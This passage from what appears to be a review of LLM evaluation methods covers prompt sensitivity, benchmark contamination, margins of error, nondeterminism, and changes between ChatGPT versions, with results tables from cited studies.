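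Hua and colleagues' results also show some sensitivity to the prompt. Students checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the reply was either right with all 12 prompts or wrong with all 12, while for the other 27% it depended on the prompt. On a set of difficult science questions, the share that depended on the prompt was 48%. The average scores stayed steady because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, but the prompt could still determine whether someone asking a single question got a right answer.

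A language model used to score answers also needs a prompt, and its wording can affect the scores. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions for five judging models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.89 when the same instructions were repeated. With reworded instructions, it fell to 0.69 on whether evidence supported an answer, 0.47 on whether an answer was correct and 0.26 on the overall quality of a reply in a conversation. People who received the same rewordings agreed at 0.80. As *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, a judge may also give different scores when the prompt stays the same, so researchers need repeated runs to separate that variation from the effect of rewording.

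This criticism applies more to open-ended grading than to Hua and colleagues' experiment. Their judge only had to compare an answer with a recorded one, and its agreement with the students was 0.92.

### Results for current models

Recent models' scores vary less when only the instruction changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku used three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert tutor and a method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

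These models had almost no room to improve, which limited how much their scores could change. But the scores of two much smaller models, which were around 60%, also changed by no more than 1.5 points. One of these smaller models had scored anywhere from 53% to 70% on a separate test of only 77 questions, so a small sample can make a model look far more sensitive to the prompt than it is.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the question itself and got less reassuring results. The figures below are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

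| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind, so a typical change would lower scores less. The team also ran each test only once, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs. Even the most harmful paraphrase hardly affected Claude, while typos and similar errors lowered both models' scores by several points. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

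GPT-5 looks stable in Ku's study but sensitive in this one, most likely because Ku let it reason before answering, while Romanou and colleagues kept its reasoning to a minimum. Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, though. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude reason step by step, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*CombEval* (2026) reports a similar result on counting problems. Rewriting the problems barely changed any model's average accuracy, but gpt-5.1 and two other models often solved one version of a problem and not the other. The newer gpt-5.5 rarely did this, and the share of problems it solved in both versions was less than one percentage point below its ordinary accuracy.

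Wording still matters on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe an imaginary creature and scores how far it departs from life on Earth. The study tested six wordings, and the correlations between the resulting model rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten replies to each new wording, so chance probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

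### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If a model answers a set of items correctly with one prompt, it can do those items even if it fails with another prompt, provided that the answers had not leaked into its training data and guessing couldn't have produced the score. A failure shows only that this version of the model failed with this prompt. If Bang and colleagues had not reworded the request for their puzzles, for example, they could have reported that ChatGPT was unable to generalise from examples.

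However, if a model fails with many different prompts, with solved examples and with lenient scoring, the best explanation is that it can't do the task. The evidence that ChatGPT was worse than fine-tuned BERT at extracting product features is fairly strong because ChatGPT still scored lower under the same scoring rule with solved examples, with reasoning steps and with voting.

A success also does not show how reliable the model is. A model that solves a problem with one prompt in ten has the ability in some sense, but few people would want to depend on it.

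### The best prompt and the typical prompt

One argument for testing with a single plain prompt is that it measures what ordinary users get, since they don't tune their prompts. This is a fair objection to studies that try dozens of prompts and report the best score. Someone who asks ChatGPT to translate a paragraph won't first compare five wordings of the request on sentences with known translations.

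A plain prompt can be worded in many ways, and the researcher's wording may not be typical. Mizrahi and colleagues found that OpenAI's models usually scored higher with a benchmark's original instructions than on average over rewordings of them. Real users also make typos, mention what they need the text for, and ask again when the answer is poor. To estimate the quality of the answers users get, a researcher would have to average results over many requests like the ones people write.

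Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend the average over many prompts for a developer who wants to show how a new model handles varied requests, and the best score for a company that will build one prompt into a product. The two figures can be far apart. On a rhyming task, the open models Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best instructions, but averaged 17% and 15%. In the invented example, system A has the higher best score and system B the higher average.

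### What better reporting costs

The simplest remedy is to use several prompts and report the number of prompts and the average and range of the scores. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of prompts. At the rate Kocoń and colleagues worked, testing ten versions of each of their prompts would have taken four to six months.

Testing prompts selectively costs less than testing them all in full. Sclar and colleagues' program concentrates on the layouts that look best or worst so far and drops the rest early. For 320 layouts, it needed 40,000 answers per task, compared with 320,000 to test every layout on 1,000 items. With GPT-3.5, this cost less than $10 per task. For judging models, Subasic and colleagues used extra prompts selectively and kept 86% of the benefit of five prompts at about twice the cost of one.

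A team that wants to report the best prompt should choose it on one set of items and score it on another. Otherwise the reported score will partly reflect luck. Suppose ten prompts would all score 70% in the long run, and a team tries each on 100 items. If luck affected each prompt independently, the highest score would be about 77% on average. When all the prompts are tested on the same items, luck affects them in partly the same way, so the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Avoiding it requires a second set of labelled items, which may be hard to find for a rare language or a clinical task. The result also stops being zero-shot in the strictest sense, because the team used labelled examples to choose the prompt.

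Each chatbot in a comparison should get its own prompt search, with the same number of attempts. Trying ten prompts on ChatGPT and one on another chatbot favours ChatGPT. Giving both the same single prompt can also be unfair, because Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent is to try several training settings, which takes computing time and some expertise. A team mainly interested in ChatGPT has little incentive to put either into the baseline.

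## Checks for test data the model had already seen

A correct answer is evidence of ability only if the model didn't already have the answer. Data contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. The early ChatGPT studies were vulnerable to this problem because most used public datasets, many of which had been online for years, and OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's training data.

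### How test items reach a model

Some test items reach a model through the web pages in its training text. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit that found test sets from the code-sharing site GitHub in C4, a web collection that several developers had used for training. Leaving out the official copy of a dataset isn't enough to keep it out of training text, because other people post copies. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) mentions two datasets that were available on the data-sharing site Hugging Face although their licences forbid it. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, include a unique string of characters so that developers can filter them out, but parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data.

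Researchers can also leak test items by pasting them into a chatbot, because the company that runs it may use them to train the next version. These items are hard to filter out because they are surrounded by instructions and sometimes contain deliberate typos.

A model that can search the web may find a test item and its answer during the test. ChatGPT could not search the web at launch, so this problem affects later studies.

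### Exposure, memorisation and inflation

It also matters whether the model saw only the test's texts, such as film reviews, or their labels too. Sainz and colleagues consider a test completely invalid if the model trained on its labels. They also warn about annotation guidelines, which often contain worked examples. Training on these guidelines teaches a model conventions that early ChatGPT usually had to infer. Seeing the texts alone is less serious, but it can still help a model by making it more familiar with that kind of writing.

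Three statements about contamination are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence:

- The data were available, so the developer could have trained on them.
- The model memorised them, so it can reproduce at least some of them.
- The score was inflated by a known amount.

The last of these is a difference between two scores:

inflation = score of the exposed model − score of the same model without the exposure

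Test data may have been available without entering the training set. Memorising an item doesn't inflate the score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway. A model may also have learned something useful from an item it can't recite. Outsiders can't measure the second score in the formula for a closed model, because they can't train a copy without the test data.

### A rise in scores without an explanation

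Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, looked for signs that earlier testing had raised ChatGPT's scores. They used stance detection, the task of deciding whether a tweet's writer is for a given target, against it, or neither. On 30 December 2022, Zhang, Ding and Jing had published a study in which ChatGPT beat most earlier systems at this task. OpenAI then released new versions of the chatbot. If OpenAI had trained them on the study's tweets, they should have scored higher on those tweets.

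Aiyappa and colleagues confirmed the original prompt by email and repeated the test. They entered 860 tweets by hand into the 30 January version of ChatGPT, at about 40 an hour. By the time they decided to add 2,157 tweets from P-Stance, another dataset in the December study, OpenAI had replaced the January version, so they ran both datasets on the 13 February version using unofficial software. The table shows macro F1, averaged over the "for" and "against" classes.

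| Target | December study | 30 January | 13 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 78.0 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Feminist movement | 72.6 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 59.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 70.0 | 78.7 | 71.9 |

On P-Stance, the February version scored only 0.3 points higher than ChatGPT had in December.

Leaked tweets or a better model could explain the rise in January. The procedure also changed. In January many tweets shared one conversation, so earlier tweets could have influenced later answers, while in February each tweet had its own conversation. Aiyappa and colleagues concluded that they could neither prove leakage nor rule it out.

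The February results make leakage from the December study less likely. If the January version had learned from the tweets, its successor must have lost most of the benefit within two weeks. Language models sometimes forget earlier material when they are trained further, so this is possible, but it requires an extra assumption. The older dataset had also been public since 2016, so OpenAI may have trained even the first ChatGPT on it, including the labels. OpenAI could have settled the question by training two copies of the model, one with the tweets and one without. Outsiders could not do this, nor could they rerun the December version.

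### How much test data researchers sent to OpenAI

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, identified 255 papers on OpenAI's models dating from between ChatGPT's release and early October 2023. Of these, 212 contained a relevant evaluation of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of the 212, the researchers used the chat window, for which OpenAI's policy stated that "we may use your content to train our models". The policy excluded data sent through the API.

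The 90 papers had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. For 142 of the datasets, researchers had sent more than 95% of the items in the part they used. The 2016 stance dataset's test set was among those that had leaked almost completely.

The 4.7 million figure probably overstates how many test items researchers sent. About 94% of the items come from datasets that the papers treated as a whole, with no separate test part. When a paper did not mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its researchers had used the full dataset. About 264,000 items, or 5.6% of the total, are known to come from test or development sets. Some teams also sent the answers, either as solved examples or as references for ChatGPT to grade texts against. The review documents the data that OpenAI was free to train on, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI trained on it.

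The same review counted unfair comparisons. In 101 of the 212 papers, the researchers did not compare ChatGPT with any open model or conventional method. In another 88, they did but used different amounts of data, typically testing ChatGPT on a random sample and the other systems on the full dataset. The remaining 23 papers, or 11%, made the comparison on equal terms. These faults would make the results less reliable even if no test data had leaked.

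### Asking the model to finish a test item

Golchin and Surdeanu looked for memorised items by asking models to complete them. They gave the model the name of the dataset, the part of it the item came from, and the beginning of the item with its label, then asked for the exact continuation. The beginning of one item from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends with "It waited at the top." GPT-4 continued with the exact sentence in the dataset, "The cat waited at the top." When the prompt did not name the dataset, GPT-4 wrote a different sentence with a similar meaning. A sensible continuation can resemble the original by chance, but naming the dataset should help only a model that has seen it.

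The study tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, using ten items from the training part of each and ten from the test or validation part. Two human experts compared the models' completions with the original text and counted one exact match, or two near matches, as contamination. For GPT-4, they flagged the test or validation parts of WNLI, AG News (news topics) and XSum (news summaries). For GPT-3.5, they flagged only the test part of XSum.

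As a check, the researchers trained a GPT-3.5 base model on parts of three datasets that GPT-3.5 had not reproduced. The trained model then reproduced at least one item from each dataset.

An exact match on a distinctive sentence is strong evidence that the sentence was in the model's training data, though it may not have come from the dataset itself. The reference summaries in XSum are the opening sentences of BBC news articles, so a model could have learned these test answers from the BBC's website.

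Failing to get a model to recite test items proves much less than succeeding. If a model can recite one item in twenty, a random sample of ten will contain none of those items about 60% of the time. Some companies also block output that closely matches their training data. Balloccu and colleagues point out that training on test data can give a model an advantage even if it cannot repeat the data.

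### Comparing older items with newer ones

A model can't have memorised an item written after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a programming benchmark that continually adds problems from three competition websites and accounts for their release dates. If a model's score is much lower on problems released after its cutoff, leaked solutions may have helped it with the older ones. The newer problems may also be harder, so researchers have to compare the difficulty of the two sets.

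*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports such a comparison for recent models, using questions that normally require a long web search. Without tools, the models answered up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an older benchmark, in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then had people write 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets.

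Part of this drop comes from ordinary, useful knowledge, so it does not measure contamination. A model trained on a lot of text about film could answer an old film question that was not in its training data, but it would have to look up the details of last month's minor earthquakes. The researchers make this distinction themselves. Comparing items by date gives clearer evidence of leaked answers in tasks that need no recent facts, such as programming and arithmetic.

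### Writing new problems of equal difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset that several early ChatGPT studies had used. People wrote all 1,205 GSM1k problems without help from a language model.

The team spent most of its effort making the two datasets equally difficult. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Another person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. The team started with 2,108 problems and kept a set whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

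It then reports two checks with people who had not written any of the problems. When 19 of them tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
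| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 75.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 |

The drops come from unrounded scores. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems despite its large drop, so it had not merely memorised answers.

GPT-3.5's drop of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. With datasets of this size, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the result is compatible with no inflation or with as much as four points. The researchers ran their tests between April and July 2024, on a later version of GPT-3.5 than the early studies had used. Their results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 could solve new school problems, but only indirect evidence about the scores from early 2023.

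A drop on GSM1k doesn't always come from leaked items either. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, which is usually higher for text the model has trained on. Models that assigned it higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have inflated its score indirectly, for instance by training it on similar problems. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

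### Memorised film records

Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested whether models had memorised MovieLens-1M, a popular collection of a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They asked each model for a film's title from its catalogue number, a user's personal details from the user's number, and the next film in a user's record. In a separate test, each model recommended films to the users. The last column shows how often the first suggestion was a film that had been withheld from the user's record.

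| Model | Titles recovered | User details recovered | Ratings records recovered | First suggestion correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.5% | 17.4% | 8.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Best conventional system | – | – | – | 4.1% |

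The titles are convincing evidence of memorisation. Catalogue numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work out from general knowledge of films that number 1 is *Toy Story*. But titles alone don't show which films a user liked.

The figures for users and ratings are less certain. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two small Llama models, using prompts optimised by a program. The share of titles recovered from the larger model rose from 2.7% to 26%, so a model may have memorised data that a single prompt fails to recover. Yet the new prompts recovered almost no user details or ratings, while the earlier study had reported 13.3% and 6.2% for the same model. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave three other models all but the last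 film in a user's record, and they produced the missing title at most 0.22% of the time. Neither study tested GPT-3.5, so the figures for that model may still be right.

Di Palma and colleagues found that models which had memorised more also tended to recommend better, and they warn that memorisation may explain the high scores. But in their own table, Llama-3.3 70B recovered far less than GPT-3.5 in every category and recommended almost equally well. Larger models also tend to be better at many tasks, whether or not they have memorised the test data. The results are a reason to distrust recommendation scores on MovieLens-1M, but they don't show how much of any score came from memorisation.

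Measuring how much exposure to test data inflates scores requires an experiment in which only the exposure changes. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang and colleagues trained an add-on for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on leaked recommendation data, then built identical recommenders on the model with and without the add-on. Leaked data from the same subject as the test raised scores substantially, while data from unrelated subjects usually lowered them. This design measures the inflation directly, but the amounts apply only to this model and these leaks.

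### Answers found during the test

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that search the web in many steps before answering. They used six medical benchmarks and ran most tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba. They looked for search results that linked to sites hosting datasets or exam questions, for pages that contained the test question, and for pages that also contained its answer.

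Leak rates varied widely between systems. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Tongyi did so for 34 of 1,273.

On MedMCQA, another exam benchmark, Tongyi found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 97.5% of these questions right, compared with 84.4% of those where only its search results looked suspicious. If it would otherwise have got 84.4% of the leaked questions right too, the leaks added about three points to its overall score of 87.3%. The estimate is rough because the two groups may differ in difficulty. But a leak of a quarter of the answers can change a score only slightly if the model would have got most of those questions right anyway.

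The paper reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for that figure is weak. It appears to come from Tongyi's scores on a set of difficult science questions, which were 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on those with no suspicious search results. The gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The detection program found pages with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to the score. On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that contamination had lowered the score, because Tongyi did better on the questions with no suspicious search results (90.2%) than on the full set.

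Wang and colleagues recommend closed test environments, private test questions and published search records. Search records let others check which pages a model opened, and this is much easier than finding out what was in its training data.

### The early ChatGPT scores

There is good evidence that much of the test data used in the early studies was available. Kocoń and colleagues thought it at least probable that ChatGPT had seen the test items for most of their tasks, and Wang, Xie and colleagues listed possible leakage as a limitation of their sentiment study. There is evidence of memorisation for a few datasets, including XSum and the film titles in MovieLens-1M. No study has measured how much contamination inflated any of the early scores.

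Memorising test data did not guarantee ChatGPT a good score. Sainz and colleagues report that it could reproduce parts of CoNLL-2003, the news dataset on which Qin and colleagues had found it far behind trained systems at finding names.

Contamination usually raises scores, so it casts more doubt on favourable findings than on unfavourable ones. If ChatGPT had seen the test items and still did worse than a fine-tuned model, its real disadvantage was probably larger than the published one. In the tests by Kocoń and colleagues, GPT-4 scored ten points higher than the earlier ChatGPT on WNLI, but probably on the same validation items from which GPT-4 could recite sentences. Some of that gain may come from memorisation, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

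## Repeating a test, with chance, sample size and changing versions

When researchers repeat a test and get a different score, they may have drawn different test items, the model may have answered the same ones differently, or the company may have changed the model. More than one of these could explain the drop in ChatGPT's translation scores that Jiao and colleagues saw between December and January.

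### The margin of error on one score

A test set of film reviews stands for all the other reviews that a researcher could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool of similar ones. The researcher wants the score on the whole pool but only has the score on the sample. If a system answers a share p of n items correctly, the typical distance between the two scores is the standard error:

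SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If many teams each drew their own sample and made an interval extending this margin above and below their score, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score for the whole pool.

For an accuracy of 80% on 50 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, which gives a margin of 11 points. On 1,000 items, the margin is 2.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

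The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. It doesn't account for a badly worded prompt, wrong gold labels or leaked answers, and a larger sample doesn't fix any of these.

### Two systems on the same items

Most early studies compared ChatGPT with another system, so the uncertainty in the difference between their scores matters more than the uncertainty in either score. If each system answers its own random set of items, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). With 1,000 items each and scores of 80% and 77%, the 95% margin of error on the three-point difference is 3.6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

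Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains with an exam why it helps to use the same items. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation is gone. A paired test uses this by looking at each item separately. Only the items on which exactly one system is right affect the difference. If a is the share that only system A gets right and b the share that only system B gets right, then

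SE of the difference = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

Here is an invented example in which A always scores 80% and B always scores 77%:

| 1,000 items for each system | Only A right | Only B right | Lead of A | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different items | – | – | 3 points | 3.6 points |
| Same items, systems mostly fail on the same ones | 70 | 40 | 3 points | 2.0 points |
| Same items, systems often fail on different ones | 165 | 135 | 3 points | 3.4 points |

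In the second row, A is probably better. In the third, the margin is still larger than the lead. All three rows have the same totals, so a reader who has only the totals can't run the paired test.

Wang offers a rough substitute. Across many benchmarks and pairs of language models, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On the 277-item RTE dataset, Kocoń and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored four points below the best system. If we treat those scores as accuracies, Wang's rule gives a margin of 3.8 points and the unpaired formula gives 5.0. The unpaired figure may be more accurate, because Wang's rule comes from comparing language models with each other, not with a specialised classifier. Either way, chance could account for most or all of the gap.

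Miller also calculates that a researcher needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the models' answers contain no randomness. With the amount of randomness that Miller assumes in a later example, and one answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions, which only the largest early test sets come near.

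### Where the formula fails

The simple formula is unreliable on very small tests. When Bang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 30 everyday-knowledge questions, it got 27 right, and the formula puts the true rate between 79% and 101%. When ChatGPT solved none of 30 puzzles, the formula gives 0% with a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that it would never solve one.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise Miller's approach for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true scores. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the intervals did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that always stays between 0% and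 100%. The Wilson interval is 74% to 97% for the 27 correct answers and 0% to 11% for the unsolved puzzles. ChatGPT's next-product score in the study by Liu and colleagues came from a single hit, probably in 74 answers, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 7.3%. That range includes the 6.5% scored by the best trained recommenders.

Miller's formula also doesn't apply directly to F1, which is calculated from counts over the whole test, not by averaging scores for single items. Most scores in Kocoń and colleagues' table are macro F1, so readers can't work out a proper margin from the score and the number of items alone. They would also need to know how many items of each class ChatGPT got right and wrong.

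The ordinary standard error can be too small when test questions are related. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller proposes a clustered standard error, which accounts for the tendency of answers within a group to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44.

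The clustered version needs a fair number of groups to work. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 school mathematics problems for a small open model. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The increase follows roughly from

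√(1 + (V − 1) × ρ)

where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. In a pilot test on other templates, ρ was 0.74, so ten variants should multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8. Widening the intervals by that factor brought their coverage close to 95%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself, which is similar to Miller's remedy, reached only 85%, because ten templates reveal too little about how much templates differ.

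### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score y, and the temperature T determines how these scores become probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(yᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(yⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "positive", with a score of 2, and "negative", with a score of 1. The model picks "positive" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the program takes the token with the highest score. The same request should then always produce the same answer.

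Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make a model give the same output every time. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's programs still varied at temperature 0, though less than at the default of 1. The cause was disputed for some time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation mainly to changes in how busy the server is.

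Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 is rounded to 1000 after each addition, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the output depends on that token.

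Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. Users of a closed model can't make this change.

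### How much the scores vary

Different wording matters little if the final answer stays the same. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured both. They ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times at temperature 0 on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. On some tasks, accuracy differed by as much as 15 points between the best and the worst run. This table gives the share of questions on which a model chose the same answer in all ten runs, when the prompt included solved examples:

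| Task | Items | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this route end where it began? | 250 | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Which shape does this code draw? | 250 | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 91.1% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 89.0% | 50.0% |

Stable answers are not necessarily correct. On college mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely changed its answer but typically got only 38% right, while GPT-4o got 69%. Longer answers tended to vary more, perhaps because each extra token is another point where two candidate tokens can be almost equally likely.

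The paper also reports a gap of about 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. The first figure counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the second only if all ten did, so the gap isn't a difference between two runs. The 15 points are more relevant to someone deciding how far to trust a published score.

Scores on other tests vary much less from run to run. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a question-answering system based on GPT-4o-mini differed by at most 0.84 points, or 13 of 1,540 questions. Kocoń and colleagues saw a similarly small fall of one point when they repeated a task after a week, and chance alone could explain it.

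Small differences between runs have more time to grow with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix software faults. They ran each setup ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the scores of its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce this difference. In one case at that setting, two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agent then looked in different places in each run, and it fixed the fault only in the second.

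Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, a researcher needs about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect one point. These numbers apply only to those 500 tasks. Wang points out that repeated runs on the same questions don't measure the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The margin of error on a single run is about four points, counting both sources of variation. Averaging many runs would remove the part that comes from the agent's varying answers, but about three points would remain because of the choice of questions.

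### Why not simply set the temperature to 0

Many researchers lower the temperature to make a score more repeatable. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model's behavior at that temperature, because the setting can change the score itself. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature may not even make the score more precise. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. Its answers to the same question no longer vary, but its scores differ more from question to question, and the total variance per question is 1/4 in both cases. Averaging several answers to each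 question at temperature 1 does reduce the variance. Two answers per question cut it by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Temperature 0 can still be a reasonable choice when a researcher can run a test only once and wants other people to get nearly the same answers. But *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models reject this setting, and *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini doesn't let users choose a temperature at all.

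### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Neither more items nor more runs help if the company has changed the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. They gave both versions the same prompts at a temperature of 0.1. These are results from the revised paper:

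| Task and what counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many happy numbers are in this range? Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions. Answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming. Accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programming. Accepted after removing other text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

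(A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

GPT-4's response rate on opinion poll questions also fell, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. Its accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences between two versions of GPT-3.5. The June version gave a different answer from the March version on 27% of the poll questions. When they ran each version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

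The selected tasks may exaggerate how much ChatGPT usually changed. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every month or every day. According to Chen and colleagues, the shifts in performance it found were mostly below 5%.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

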